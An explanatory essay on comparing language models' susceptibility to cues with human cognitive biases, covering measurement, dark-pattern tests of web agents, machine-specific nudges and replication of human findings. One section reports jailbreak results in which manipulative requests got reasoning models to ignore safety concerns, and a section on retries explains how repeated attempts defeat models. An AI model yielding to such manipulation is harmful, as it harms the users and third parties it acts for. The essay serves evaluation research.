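# Human cognitive biases and conditioning as benchmarks for how easily language models are swayed

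## Cognitive biases, conditioning and how susceptibility is measured

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard, such as logic, probability or consistency. Psychologists often demonstrate one by showing that people answer two short problems differently when the problems differ only in a detail that should not affect the answer. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text, so researchers can give them the same problems. They often use the human result as a benchmark for how easily a few well-chosen words can sway a model. Some researchers have also tried to condition models roughly as Ivan Pavlov conditioned dogs.

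The cue is the detail an experimenter varies to influence the answer. It can be a number, a wording, a preselected option or other people's opinions, and there is a well-known experiment for each.

### Four biases

Anchoring is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. The 20-point gap is hard to justify as reasoning, because participants could see that the number came from a wheel, which carries no information about the United Nations. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the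 gap.

Framing is the effect of describing the same outcomes in different words. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read the same programmes described in terms of deaths. The first would result in 400 deaths for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain option. Neither choice is a mistake by itself. The evidence of bias is entirely in the difference between the groups, because consistent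 choices would not depend on the wording.

The default effect is the tendency to stay with whatever applies if one does nothing. Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Some had to imagine a move to a state where nobody is a donor without signing up, others a state where everybody is a donor unless they opt out, and a third group chose with no default at all. Switching took one mouse click. Agreement was about twice as high under opt-out as under opt-in. A default is a typical nudge, meaning a change in how options appear that shifts choices without removing any of them or greatly changing the incentives. (An interface that steers users against their own interest is a dark pattern.)

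Johnson and Goldstein suggest that people may stay with a default because deciding takes effort, because giving up the present state feels like a loss, or because they read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. The last possibility makes defaults a difficult test of bias, since following a recommendation is not obviously an error. If the default carries some information, a sensible chooser should move a little towards it.

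Conformity is a shift towards the answer that others give. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seated one student in a group whose other members were secretly working for the experimenter. The task was to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length, and on 12 of 18 rounds the others all gave the same wrong answer aloud. People make mistakes on such lines less than 1% of the time without group pressure, but the 123 students facing a wrong majority made them in 36.8% of their choices. One opponent had almost no effect (3.6% errors), while three produced most of the full effect (31.8%). About a quarter of the students never gave in. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, an article on how the history of social psychology is told, criticizes retellings for dwelling on the conformity when, by its count, roughly 68% of answers on the 12 rounds with a wrong majority were independent.

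### Pavlov's procedure

People show the four biases above without any training in the laboratory, whereas classical conditioning is a kind of learning that the experimenter has to produce. OpenStax's textbook chapter *6.2 Classical Conditioning* defines an unconditioned stimulus (US) as one that triggers a response without any learning, as food in the mouth triggers saliva. A neutral signal becomes a conditioned stimulus (CS) when pairing it with the US makes it trigger the response too.

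Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, explains the technique. A small operation moved the opening of the dog's salivary duct to the outside of its cheek so that the experimenter could measure saliva in drops. In the stage called acquisition, the dog heard a metronome on several occasions and immediately received food each time. After that, when the metronome sounded alone, saliva began to flow after 9 seconds, and eleven drops came in 45 seconds.

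The order of events is essential to conditioning. Pavlov's colleague Krestovnikov put acid in a dog's mouth and let it smell vanillin 5 to 10 seconds later. After 427 repetitions, the vanillin still didn't trigger a response. When a smell came before the acid, 20 pairings were enough. So the signal has to come early enough to predict the event, and happening close to it in time is not sufficient. Anyone who reports conditioning an animal or a machine ought to include a control in which the signal comes after the event.

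Extinction is the fading of a learned response when the signal keeps coming without the event. Pavlov sounded a metronome for 30 seconds at a time, at two-minute intervals, without giving food. By the last reading, the dog took 13 seconds to respond and produced 3 drops of saliva. Twenty-three minutes later, the same sound produced 6 drops after 5 seconds. Pavlov concluded from such spontaneous recovery that extinction suppresses the learned connection rather than destroying it. Later work found other ways for the response to return. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes reinstatement, in which the response returns after the animal receives the unconditioned stimulus (such as food) alone, and renewal, in which it returns when the animal is put back where it was first trained. These recoveries are also evidence against the simplest theories of conditioning, such as the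 Rescorla-Wagner equation, which treat extinction as unlearning.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and repeatedly adjusts the weights a little so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on judgments by people or other models about which of several answers is better. Developers now also train heavily on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

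Language models are usually expected to show human-like biases because they learn mainly from human text and reproduce its patterns, a reason also given in *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025). But that text includes both writing by people who fall for framing and articles explaining the disease problem and its result, so a human-looking answer could come from either source.

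A language model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but the prompt, the text in front of the model when it answers, can still change its behaviour a good deal. If the prompt contains ten examples in which an invented word precedes bad news, the model may start to treat the word as a bad sign. Researchers call this in-context learning. The effect lasts only as long as the text is there, so a new conversation starts without it unless the product saves notes and inserts them again. Pavlov's dogs, by contrast, still responded to the metronome in later sessions. "Conditioning a language model" can mean either putting such pairings into a prompt or training the weights on them, and we can infer little about one from results on the other.

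Because a model's weights are fixed, an experimenter can put the same question to it thousands of times, with and without the cue, and no attempt affects the next. People remember the question, so Tversky and Kahneman needed two groups of students.

### Measuring susceptibility

Susceptibility is how much a cue that should not matter changes the rate of a given response:

$$\text{susceptibility} = P(\text{target response with cue}) - P(\text{target response without cue})$$

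The target response is the one the cue pushes towards, and the result is in percentage points. Zero means the cue had no effect, and a negative number means it made the target response less likely.

The second term is easy to leave out, but results can be badly misread without it. In the organ donor experiment, 79% of the group with no default agreed to donate, and the opt-out group did not differ significantly from them. So the opt-out default had almost no effect, and nearly all the difference between the two defaults came from the opt-in default lowering agreement. Johnson and Goldstein could see this only because they included the group with no default.

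Some tests, such as the disease problem, have no neutral version, so the best available measure is the gap between responses to two opposite cues, which tends to look larger than a shift from a neutral baseline. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's line experiment in Bern and found 33% errors when the majority was wrong and almost none when it was right. They also asked political questions after the group had unanimously answered yes or no. For example, 72% agreed that trade unions should have more power after a unanimous yes, compared with 29% after a unanimous no. The average gap over five questions was 38 points, which Franzen and Mader consider strikingly close to the line result. But this gap combines the effects of both group answers. If the two effects were equally strong, each shifted agreement by about 19 points from what it would have been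 without a group, well below the 33 points in the line experiment.

Tests on models often use a different score. Knipper and colleagues gave 45 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 (both well behind the leading systems of December 2026), scenarios written to invite eight biases, and measured the share of biased answers. One of their examples offers a sure 100 coins or a gamble with an 80% chance of gaining 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so taking the sure 100 counts as bias. But a model might take the 100 for some other reason, and might do so just as often if the possible loss were removed. A model that gives the "biased" answer 40% of the time both with and without the cue scores badly on this measure, though its susceptibility is zero.

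The probabilities for people and models also measure different things. In people, 37% mostly describes a population, because some of Asch's students never yielded and others yielded nearly every time. For a single model, the probability is a rate over repeated answers or over many wordings of the same problem.

The choice of scale also matters. In an invented example, people and a model choose between two phone plans. Plan B costs more and adds extras that few customers need. The cue is a coloured box around plan B.

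| | Choose B without the box | Choose B with the box | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 60% | +20 | +0.81 |
| Model | 1% | 10% | +9 | +2.40 |

The odds of a response are its probability divided by the probability of anything else, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For the people, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1.5 (40% to 60%), and ln 1.5 − ln 0.67 is 0.81. For the model, they rise elevenfold, from 1/99 to 1/9 (1% to 10%), and ln 11 is 2.40. People are more than twice as susceptible as the model when the shift is measured in percentage points, but the model is about three times as susceptible as people when it is measured in log-odds. A model that went from 90% to 99% would also shift by 9 percentage points and 2.40 in log-odds.

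Which of two real effects is larger can depend on the scale. In percentage points, the disease problem (22% to 72%) has a larger effect than Asch's majority (under 1% to 36.8%), about 50 against 36. In log-odds, Asch's majority has the larger effect, at least 4.0 against 2.2. More generally, two factors whose effects add up on one scale can appear to interact on another, a point that *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* makes for experiments on belief. Whether a cue works better on models than on people is a question about an interaction, so the answer can depend on the scale.

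Percentage points show how many decisions the box will change, which is 200 in a thousand for the people and 90 for the model. Log-odds better reflect the strength of the cue, because they account for how little room a rate has to move near 0% or 100%. But near those limits, a few answers can change the log-odds a lot. If a model picks plan B three times in a hundred instead of once, its log-odds rise by 1.1, more than the entire effect in people, because of just two answers. At exactly 0% or 100%, log-odds are undefined. A simple remedy is to publish the rates with and without the cue, so that readers can work out either figure.

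### Three claims a comparison can serve

The easiest claim to support when comparing a model's result with a human one is that the model errs in the same direction as people. It requires only the signs of two differences, and each sign is the same on both scales. The claim is true in the phone plan example.

A stronger claim is that the model errs by as much as people do. This claim depends on the scale and on the source of the human baseline, the result from people used as the standard. In a matched comparison, people and models face the same task, cues and scoring. A borrowed baseline comes from an earlier study with other materials or conditions, and such figures change easily with the conditions. When Franzen and Mader paid participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the error rate fell from 33% to 25%. A model that errs 30% of the time on a reworded version of the line task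 therefore does better than people without that payment and worse than people with it.

The most important claim, that a model is safe enough to rely on because people err too, does not follow from either of the other two. Suppose that the phone plan figures are right and the seller cares only about points, so that the model looks like the more robust customer. The seller can still test a thousand box colours on the model overnight, keep the one that works best, and show it to every copy of the model that shops there. But a model just as biased as people may be acceptable where somebody checks its choices before any payment is made.

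## Arguments for and against using people as the standard

The published reviews of a study of web agents contain a cautious version of the argument that a model is acceptable because people err too. A web agent is a program that lets a language model operate a browser for a user, for example to find the best-reviewed water bottle. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) built TrickyArena, a set of four imitation websites with 14 dark patterns that could be switched on and off. One pattern slips a warranty into the shopping basket. Another shows a bright "accept all" button for cookies and hides the refusal behind "more options". Six agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, went through 88 scenarios three times each, with one dark pattern per scenario. On average, they fell for the pattern 41% of the time.

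The programme committee of the security conference that accepted Ersoy and colleagues' study listed the lack of a human baseline as a concern. If people are fooled at roughly the same rate as the models, the committee wrote, the problem is "perhaps less concerning". Ersoy and colleagues agreed that a baseline would help, but they chose not to take one from published studies of people, which used different dark patterns, interfaces and scenarios. Producing their own would have meant recruiting a representative sample and keeping participants from becoming suspicious of the sites, and they left that to later work. They were right not to use a published baseline, because human error rates can depend heavily on the design of the experiment. Paying participants one Swiss franc per correct answer changed the error rate in Franzen and Mader's line experiment by 8 percentage points, and error rates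 on two different websites could easily differ by more.

### Three arguments for a human baseline

The committee's concern depends on two premises: a failure rate is high or low only in comparison with something, and people are the comparison that readers understand best. If both are true, the 41% failure rate means little until somebody tests people on the same sites.

The first premise is true, but people are only one possible reference, and the wrong one for some questions. In TrickyArena, the runs without a dark pattern had no cookie pop-up, so researchers can't tell from them how often the agents would accept cookies if both buttons were equally easy to find. They could find out by testing the agents on a plain pop-up, but not by testing people. The agents can also serve as references for each other. Ersoy and colleagues ran agents on the same sites with the same GPT-4o and scored their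 susceptibility from 12.1% for an agent called Agent-E to 72.3% for one called Skyvern, so a buyer can learn a lot from the study without any human figure.

A better argument for the human baseline is that an agent may replace a person. A company deciding whether an agent should take over purchasing from an employee cares how many more or fewer bad purchases it will make after the switch. To estimate that, it needs the employee's error rate as well as the agent's.

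The human benchmark has to come from the people whom the agent would replace, doing the job it would take over. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, looks at a well-known comparison of ChatGPT with doctors. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions good or very good, against 22% of the doctors' answers. But the doctors were replying to strangers on a Reddit forum, and a clinic would want to know how doctors do with patients in front of them. The opposite mistake is to score a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do, such as an imaginary shopper who reads every cookie notice. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation". Some agents replace nobody, so there is no human error rate to beat. Few people, for example, would compare two hundred water bottles by hand.

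The last argument in favour is that researchers who test models can use experimental designs from psychology instead of inventing new ones. Psychologists have spent more than a century learning how to vary one cue, hold the rest constant and compare groups, and the strengths and weaknesses of their designs are known.

An experiment that changes one detail for a person may change many for a model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a model played a shopper. When they told it that a product cost $8 instead of $5, the model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices were different too, so its probability of buying at first rose with the price. Telling the model that the price was part of an experiment produced a sensible demand curve, but a shopper who knows about the experiment may not behave like an ordinary one. People also make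 such inferences, as when they read a default as a recommendation. Designs from human studies are therefore worth borrowing, but researchers have to check again, with a model, that each one changes only the cue it is meant to test.

### What a bias score means for a model

Even a clean experiment doesn't establish what its score measures. Construct validity is the evidence that a score means what its name suggests, for example that a "conformity" score reflects conformity. Lin applies a demanding version to language models, in which a test measures an attribute only if the tested system has that attribute and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score.

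Probably the most common objection to human benchmarks among psychologists is that a model may behave as people do for different reasons. The name of a human bias usually implies an explanation. When Asch's students repeated a wrong answer that everyone else had given, a natural explanation is that they feared standing out. A prompt such as "Everyone agrees with X. What do you think?" may sway a model because such sentences are often followed by agreement in its training text. A model that yields in 37% of cases would then match only the students' rate, and we could not use what we know about the students to predict anything else about the model.

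For many practical purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model is swayed by the same mechanism as a person. The owner of an unwanted warranty has paid for it whichever mechanism led to the click. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) make a similar point about abilities in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They call it mechanistic chauvinism to assume that a model lacks a real ability whenever it succeeds by a method people don't use. A network that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person adds that way. By the same reasoning, a model that gives in to a majority has been swayed, even if the mechanism is unlike a person's.

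The cause of yielding matters when predicting the effect of a new cue or remedy. If students yield because they are afraid of standing out, letting them answer in private should help. There is no particular reason to expect privacy to help a model whose answers follow patterns of agreement in text.

Lin's "dual-validity" framework determines how much evidence a claim needs by considering both what the score means and whether the experiment justifies a conclusion about cause and effect. More ambitious claims need more evidence. Researchers who use a model to sort survey answers need to show only that it sorts them accurately and reliably. Those who describe a model's own behaviour in psychological terms need evidence that the terms fit. Those who claim that a model simulates people must also show that the match with human data survives changes of wording and format. The most ambitious claim,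 that a model explains human thought, requires evidence about the model's internal processes.

Under this scheme, the statement "adding a unanimous majority raised the rate of wrong answers by 20 points" requires a reliable measurement and a controlled experiment, and the statement "the model is conformist" requires more. Even the first statement can be wrong, because a model's answers can depend on how the question is worded. Lin reports a finding by Oh and Demberg that many of a model's apparent moral preferences reversed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were changed to "(A)" and "(B)". An experimenter who tests a majority's influence with a single wording therefore can't tell how much of the result is due to the majority. Repeating the test with many wordings is tedious but inexpensive, and it would help separate the two effects.

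### Performance and competence

A related difficulty is that a system can fail a test for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. Linguists and psychologists separate competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what the system does on a particular occasion. An exam result can misrepresent a student's competence, because a good student may panic and a weak one may cheat. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines and examines when a difference in behaviour reflects a deep difference in capacity and when it is superficial.

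Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers more readily accept that a language model's good score may not show ability than that a bad score may not show its absence. In one of their examples, Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled the grammar of sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, including on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The human advantage in the original result came from how the experimenters had set up the comparison.

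Millière and Rathkopf think human abilities are a sensible place to start when looking for abilities in models, but that a model should not have to resemble people to count as having an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes up their idea of anthropocentric bias and includes in it the habit of holding models to standards that people would not meet either. This is an argument for testing people as well. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, a change of wording shifted students' choices by 50 percentage points, and researchers should take that into account before calling a model irrational because wording shifts its choices too.

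Poor performance can also make a system look less susceptible than it is. Agent-E's rate of 12.1% in TrickyArena is less impressive given that, in 66.3% of all its runs with a dark pattern, it avoided the pattern but also failed the task. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 such runs by the three weakest agents. In most of them, the agent had got stuck or given up before it reached the trick, so it had no chance to fall for it.

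The published breakdown allows a fairer comparison, limited to completed tasks. Agent-E completed the task and fell for the pattern in 8.3% of runs, and completed the task without falling for it in 21.6%. It therefore fell for the pattern in 28% of the runs where it completed the task (8.3 out of 29.9). The same calculation gives 72% for Skyvern. Agent-E still does better, though some of the gap may exist because the tasks it completed were easier. If researchers test people on TrickyArena, the participants will presumably finish nearly every task, so completed tasks will be the better basis for comparing them with agents.

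### Limits of time and attention

People have good reasons for some of their shortcuts. Economists who work on "rational inattention" assume that information takes effort to obtain. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) summarizes the theory as saying that a hidden signal may not be worth investigating. Suppose a shopper could spend a minute checking the basket for extras, with a 2% chance of finding an unwanted $10 warranty. The check saves 20 cents on average. If the shopper values time at $18 an hour, the minute costs 30 cents, so not checking is the better policy. The same policy would be a mistake for an agent that can check for one cent.

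The argument against the human standard is that people make some of their errors because they are saving scarce time and attention. Time and attention are less scarce for models, if they are scarce at all, so the same error rate is a worse result for a model than for a person.

The reply is that models have limits too. A model that must answer at once can do only a fixed amount of computation before it produces its first word. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that could repeat an internal step as often as its operators chose. In their example, somebody who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars needs bigger jars because something is too big, and the model has to fill in what that is. After a few repetitions the model preferred "jars", and after more it preferred "glow sticks", the correct answer. Writing out reasoning before answering helps models in a similar way.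 A model's errors in quick answers may therefore be as excusable as a tired shopper's.

A model's operator can usually buy more computation, but there is no equivalent way to extend a shopper's attention span. It therefore seems more useful to ask how much extra computation it would take to remove an error than whether people make it too. Researchers could find this out by testing the model at several levels of reasoning effort, but not by comparing it with a human baseline.

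### Copies and retries

Comparing average error rates also leaves out how errors cluster. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a trick that works on one is likely to work on the others. Total harm depends on whether errors happen separately or together, so two groups with the same average error rate can carry very different risks.

Suppose that N shoppers meet a new trick, that each has a probability p of falling for it, and that ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The expected number of victims is Np whatever the correlation, but the variance is

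$$\text{variance} = N\,p(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

For 1,000 shoppers and p = 10%, the expected number who fall for the trick is 100. If the shoppers err independently (ρ = 0), the standard deviation is about 9, and the number will nearly always be between 70 and 130. With a correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation is 68. With perfect correlation it is 300, because either nobody falls for the trick or all 1,000 do. A bank that can refund 100 bad payments in a day may be unable to refund 1,000.

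The correlation is probably higher among copies of one agent than among people, but how much higher is an open question, and the variance is very sensitive to it. Lin points out that a thousand answers from one model are not like answers from a thousand participants, because they all come from the same network with the same training. Lin also cites simulations by Aher and colleagues that failed to reproduce the "wisdom of crowds", in which the average of many people's guesses is more accurate than most of the guesses. The effect depends on independent errors, which the simulated people did not make. This evidence is indirect because it concerns factual estimates, not attempts at manipulation. The spread from 12% to 72% in TrickyArena suggests a weaker correlation. All six agents used GPT-4o, so the software around a model can make a large difference to which tricks succeed. People's errors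 are not independent either, because a good scam works on many people.

Shared weights also have an advantage, because a developer can repair a fault once for every copy. A company has to train its employees one at a time, and some will forget.

Retries make matters worse for a different reason. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, borrows a familiar point from computer security: even if a single attack hardly ever works, enough attempts make success almost certain. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

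$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A person and a model with the same error rate on one attempt are not equally easy to exploit. A clerk who gets the same strange request for the fifth time becomes suspicious or calls a supervisor, but a model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of the first four. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500.

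The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but sometimes they aren't. A model set to give its most probable answer will tend to give the same refusal to the same prompt, so the attacker has to keep finding new wordings. The company that runs the model can also keep a record across conversations and block an account after twenty suspicious requests. A scammer can retry on people too, by writing to a million of them, though a message that works on one person may fail on the next. An attacker who finds a message that works on a model can reuse it on the model's copies. A sensible test would therefore report the success rate after 10 or 100 attempts as well as after one, with and without the real service's monitoring.

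### Cues that move only machines

Researchers who borrow tests from psychology measure how models respond to things known to influence people. But some cues influence models and have almost no effect on people, so a model could match or beat people on every one of these tests and still be easy to steer.

Agents can be swayed in ways that studies of human shoppers would not lead anyone to look for. TrickyArena contains a small example, in which the agent BrowserUse ignored a news site's request for donations when it was the only dark pattern on the page, but clicked "donate now" when three pop-ups were also active. Ersoy and colleagues found that the agent was operating parts of the page behind open pop-ups, which a person using the site can't do.

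Frey and Ethayarajh looked for machine-specific influence on a much larger scale. They define a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making things materially worse for people. A seller may create one by accident when copying a successful competitor. They studied over six million product listings from Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, including 1.06 million from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022.

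They first had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select or pass on each listing. Then they trained one copy of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict those decisions from the text of the listings, and another copy to predict them with no text. They call the improvement due to the text, measured in bits, machine-usable information. It can be at most one bit in a sample with equal numbers of "select" and "pass" decisions. Older listings supplied 0.645 bits, and newer ones supplied 0.143 bits more, out of the remaining 0.355. The predictor's typical confidence in the correct decision (its geometric mean) was about 78% for older listings and about 86% for newer ones.

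People showed no such change. Respondents judged how well someone who had seen a listing could predict their own choice, and by this measure the newer listings carried 0.015 bits less information than the older ones (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.044 to 0.014).

Frey and Ethayarajh ruled out some ordinary explanations for the rise. Having a model rewrite old listings raised the figure by only 0.019 bits, so AI-polished prose does not fully explain it. Drug descriptions written to a fixed template showed no increase over the same period. On Etsy, the increase was largest after ChatGPT could search live listings in late 2024, and it was absent for art and collectibles, where buyers tend to dislike AI. Still, the data are observational, and Frey and Ethayarajh do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change.

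A larger limitation is that the study measures how predictable a listing makes an agent's decision, which is different from how easily the agent is swayed. A listing counts as more informative even if it makes rejection easier to predict, as the word "junk" did. The study therefore shows that sellers' text has become better suited to settling a model's decision either way, but not that sellers have become better at getting models to buy. The human and machine figures are also not a matched comparison, because the human figure comes from people's estimates of their own predictability and the machine figure comes from a trained predictor. The study does establish fairly well that a marketplace can change a lot for machines while a test on people detects no change.

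A defender of human benchmarks can accept all this as evidence that tests based on human biases are incomplete, and as a reason to add automated searches for cues that sway models. Human data are still useful for cues that affect only models, because they show that a person reading the same page probably won't notice anything wrong.

### Deliberation as a human advantage

Millière gives a more specific reason to think that people and models differ, based on requests that set two norms against each other, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. A student might ask, for example, for help with a one-sided debate speech in favour of something hateful. People can stop and reason about which norm matters more in the case at hand, which makes them hard to manipulate. Developers train models on preferred answers to particular kinds of request, which gives the models tendencies to help and to refuse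 but no method for settling a conflict between them. Models should therefore be much more likely than people to follow whichever norm the wording of the request makes more prominent.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are an obvious test of this. Millière tried several known manipulative requests on one of them, DeepSeek R1, and they often worked. The model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a safety concern that its answer ignored. OpenAI's o1 did better than the older GPT-4o on a standard set of manipulative requests, but it failed against 28% of the most effective ones. In a public contest, attackers succeeded against o1 slightly more often than against GPT-4o.

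These results show that reasoning in general was not enough, but models may still be able to acquire the kind of deliberation Millière has in mind. OpenAI trained o1 with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The method reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals, as one would expect if deliberation helps and training can supply at least some of it. Both models are also well behind the leading systems of December 2026, so the 28% is weak evidence of how those systems would do.

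The argument's claim about people has less support than its claim about models. Millière finds it hard to imagine a person falling for the requests that worked on R1, and that seems right. But attackers selected those requests because they worked on models, so using them to compare people and models is lopsided. People do fall for tricks that con artists have perfected on them, and a comparison using those tricks would be just as lopsided. As Millière acknowledges, people under time pressure, stress or a heavy workload often fail to deliberate at all. A fair test would give office workers and models the same plausible request from a supposed colleague, with the same rules and the same time to think. Without such a test, it is reasonable to guess that people with time to think are harder to sway than models, but that guess is too uncertain to use as a baseline.

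### Faults that can be fixed

The remaining objection is that if we excuse a model's fault because people have it too, we may leave it in place even when a few weeks of work would remove it. How much error we should tolerate depends on how much we could prevent with reasonable effort, and developers can change a model in ways that nobody can change a person. Millière compares the case to self-driving cars, which we want to be safer than human drivers, and adds that the required margin should grow with the harm a system could do.

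However, a standard that no system meets can also do harm. If an agent makes half as many bad purchases as the employee it would replace, rejecting it for making any at all leads to more bad purchases. Human performance is a reasonable minimum, since an agent that does worse than the person it replaces needs some other advantage to justify the switch. But it is a poor target, because matching it doesn't show whether further improvement would be easy.

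Testing is needed to find out how easily agents can be made less susceptible. Ersoy and colleagues added warnings to the agents' instructions in two of their scenarios. The most effective warnings named the particular dark pattern and explained how to avoid it, which reduced susceptibility by 31.8%, to 43.0%. A user who could write such a warning would already know about the dark pattern, so a line in the prompt could not fix this particular fault.

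## How reliable the human results are

Human performance can serve as a minimum for agents only if researchers know what it is. Some famous effects in psychology shrank or vanished when other laboratories repeated the experiments, and a benchmark based on one of those effects would set the wrong minimum.

### Which biases survived replication

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, retested 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them from the United States. Every sample did the same short experiments in a web browser, so differences in procedure are unlikely to explain differences in results. The project, usually called Many Labs, reported its results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group differ. By convention,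 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently, and anchoring was among the strongest. Participants estimated four quantities, such as the population of Chicago, after seeing a number that was far too high or far too low. The anchor had a significant effect on all four questions in all 36 samples, with d between 1.17 and 2.42. Some of this effect may be sensible use of evidence, because Klein and colleagues supplied the anchor as information, whereas the original experimenters had first asked whether the true figure was above or below it. Participants who took the anchor as a hint had a reason to move towards it, unlike those who saw a number from Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune.

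The two experiments that clearly failed to replicate in Many Labs were on social priming, the idea that a cue with no apparent connection to a task can change people's attitudes or behaviour. In one, participants guessed the time of day in four photographs, and half the participants saw an American flag in two of them. In the original study, seeing the flag made people's political answers more conservative. In the original version of the other experiment, a faint picture of $100 bills behind a questionnaire made people more supportive of the existing social system. Many Labs tested thousands of participants in each experiment and found almost no effect.

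A second project, *Many Labs 2*, repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, and 15 of them (54%) produced a significant effect in the original direction. The project also tested a subtler kind of anchor. Participants estimated what share of a new phone's sales would come from their own region, and the phone was called either P17 or P97. In the original study, the higher number raised the average estimate from 51.9% to 58.1%. In the replication, with 6,826 people, the averages were 49.0% for P17 and 49.9% for P97. So anchoring is robust when people have to consider the number, but a number that only appears in a product's name seems to have little or no effect.

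| Effect | Original d | Replication d |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, four questions | 0.93 (calculated differently) | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| Disease problem (framing) | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Number in a phone's name | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| American flag and conservatism | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Picture of money and support for the system | 0.80 | −0.02 |

Small studies and selective publication can together make an effect look larger than it is. With 20 people in each group, only a large difference reaches statistical significance. If journals mostly print significant results, the small studies they print will mostly overestimate the effect. For example, an experiment with 41 people found that a hard-to-read font raised the share of correct answers to logic puzzles from 42% to 64%. The comparable part of *Many Labs 2* had 2,580 people and found no benefit. *Selection Bias, Vote Counting, and Money-Priming Effects*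 (Vadillo, Hardwicke and Shanks, 2016) found statistical signs of selective reporting across the literature on money priming.

The human baseline for these priming effects is therefore about zero. A model that becomes more conservative when it sees a flag in a photograph is more susceptible than people are, although the original study would suggest that it was responding as people do.

### How an inflated human effect flatters a model

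The disease problem replicated, but the effect was about half the original size. The choices of Tversky and Kahneman's students had differed by 50 percentage points between the two wordings. The replication's d of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of about 29 points, assuming the two groups were the same size and choices overall split about evenly.

The same model can look robust or susceptible depending on which human study it is compared with. Suppose that a model chooses the certain option 65% of the time when the text mentions lives saved and 30% of the time when it mentions deaths, a gap of 35 points. That is 70% of the gap among the original students, so the model looks fairly robust. But it is about 20% larger than the gap among the people in Many Labs, so by that comparison the model is more susceptible than humans.

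An original study can also set the benchmark too low. Rugg reported in 1941 that 62% of Americans would not allow speeches against democracy, while only 46% would forbid them. The effect size (d) was 0.65, but Many Labs found 1.96 for the same pair of questions. A model with an effect between those two would seem more easily swayed than Rugg's respondents but less easily swayed than recent ones. Americans may have changed since 1941, but even then Rugg's result would be an outdated baseline.

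### The size of an average nudge

Researchers disagree about the average effect of nudges across hundreds of studies. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 effect sizes from 212 publications and found an average d of 0.43. It also found moderate publication bias, meaning that positive results were more likely to be published, but did not correct the 0.43 average for it.

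Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) made the correction in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Their method fits many statistical models of how results might have gone missing and gives more weight to those that predict the data well. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

Maier and colleagues' results leave open whether nudges work on average, although the title of their article is easy to misread as evidence that they don't. They calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For all nudges together, the factor was 0.95, so the data fitted an average effect of zero and an average effect above zero about equally well. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average effect was 0.11 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. Of the three types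 of nudge they compared, only nudges that provide information had strong evidence against an average effect, at 34 to one. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults.

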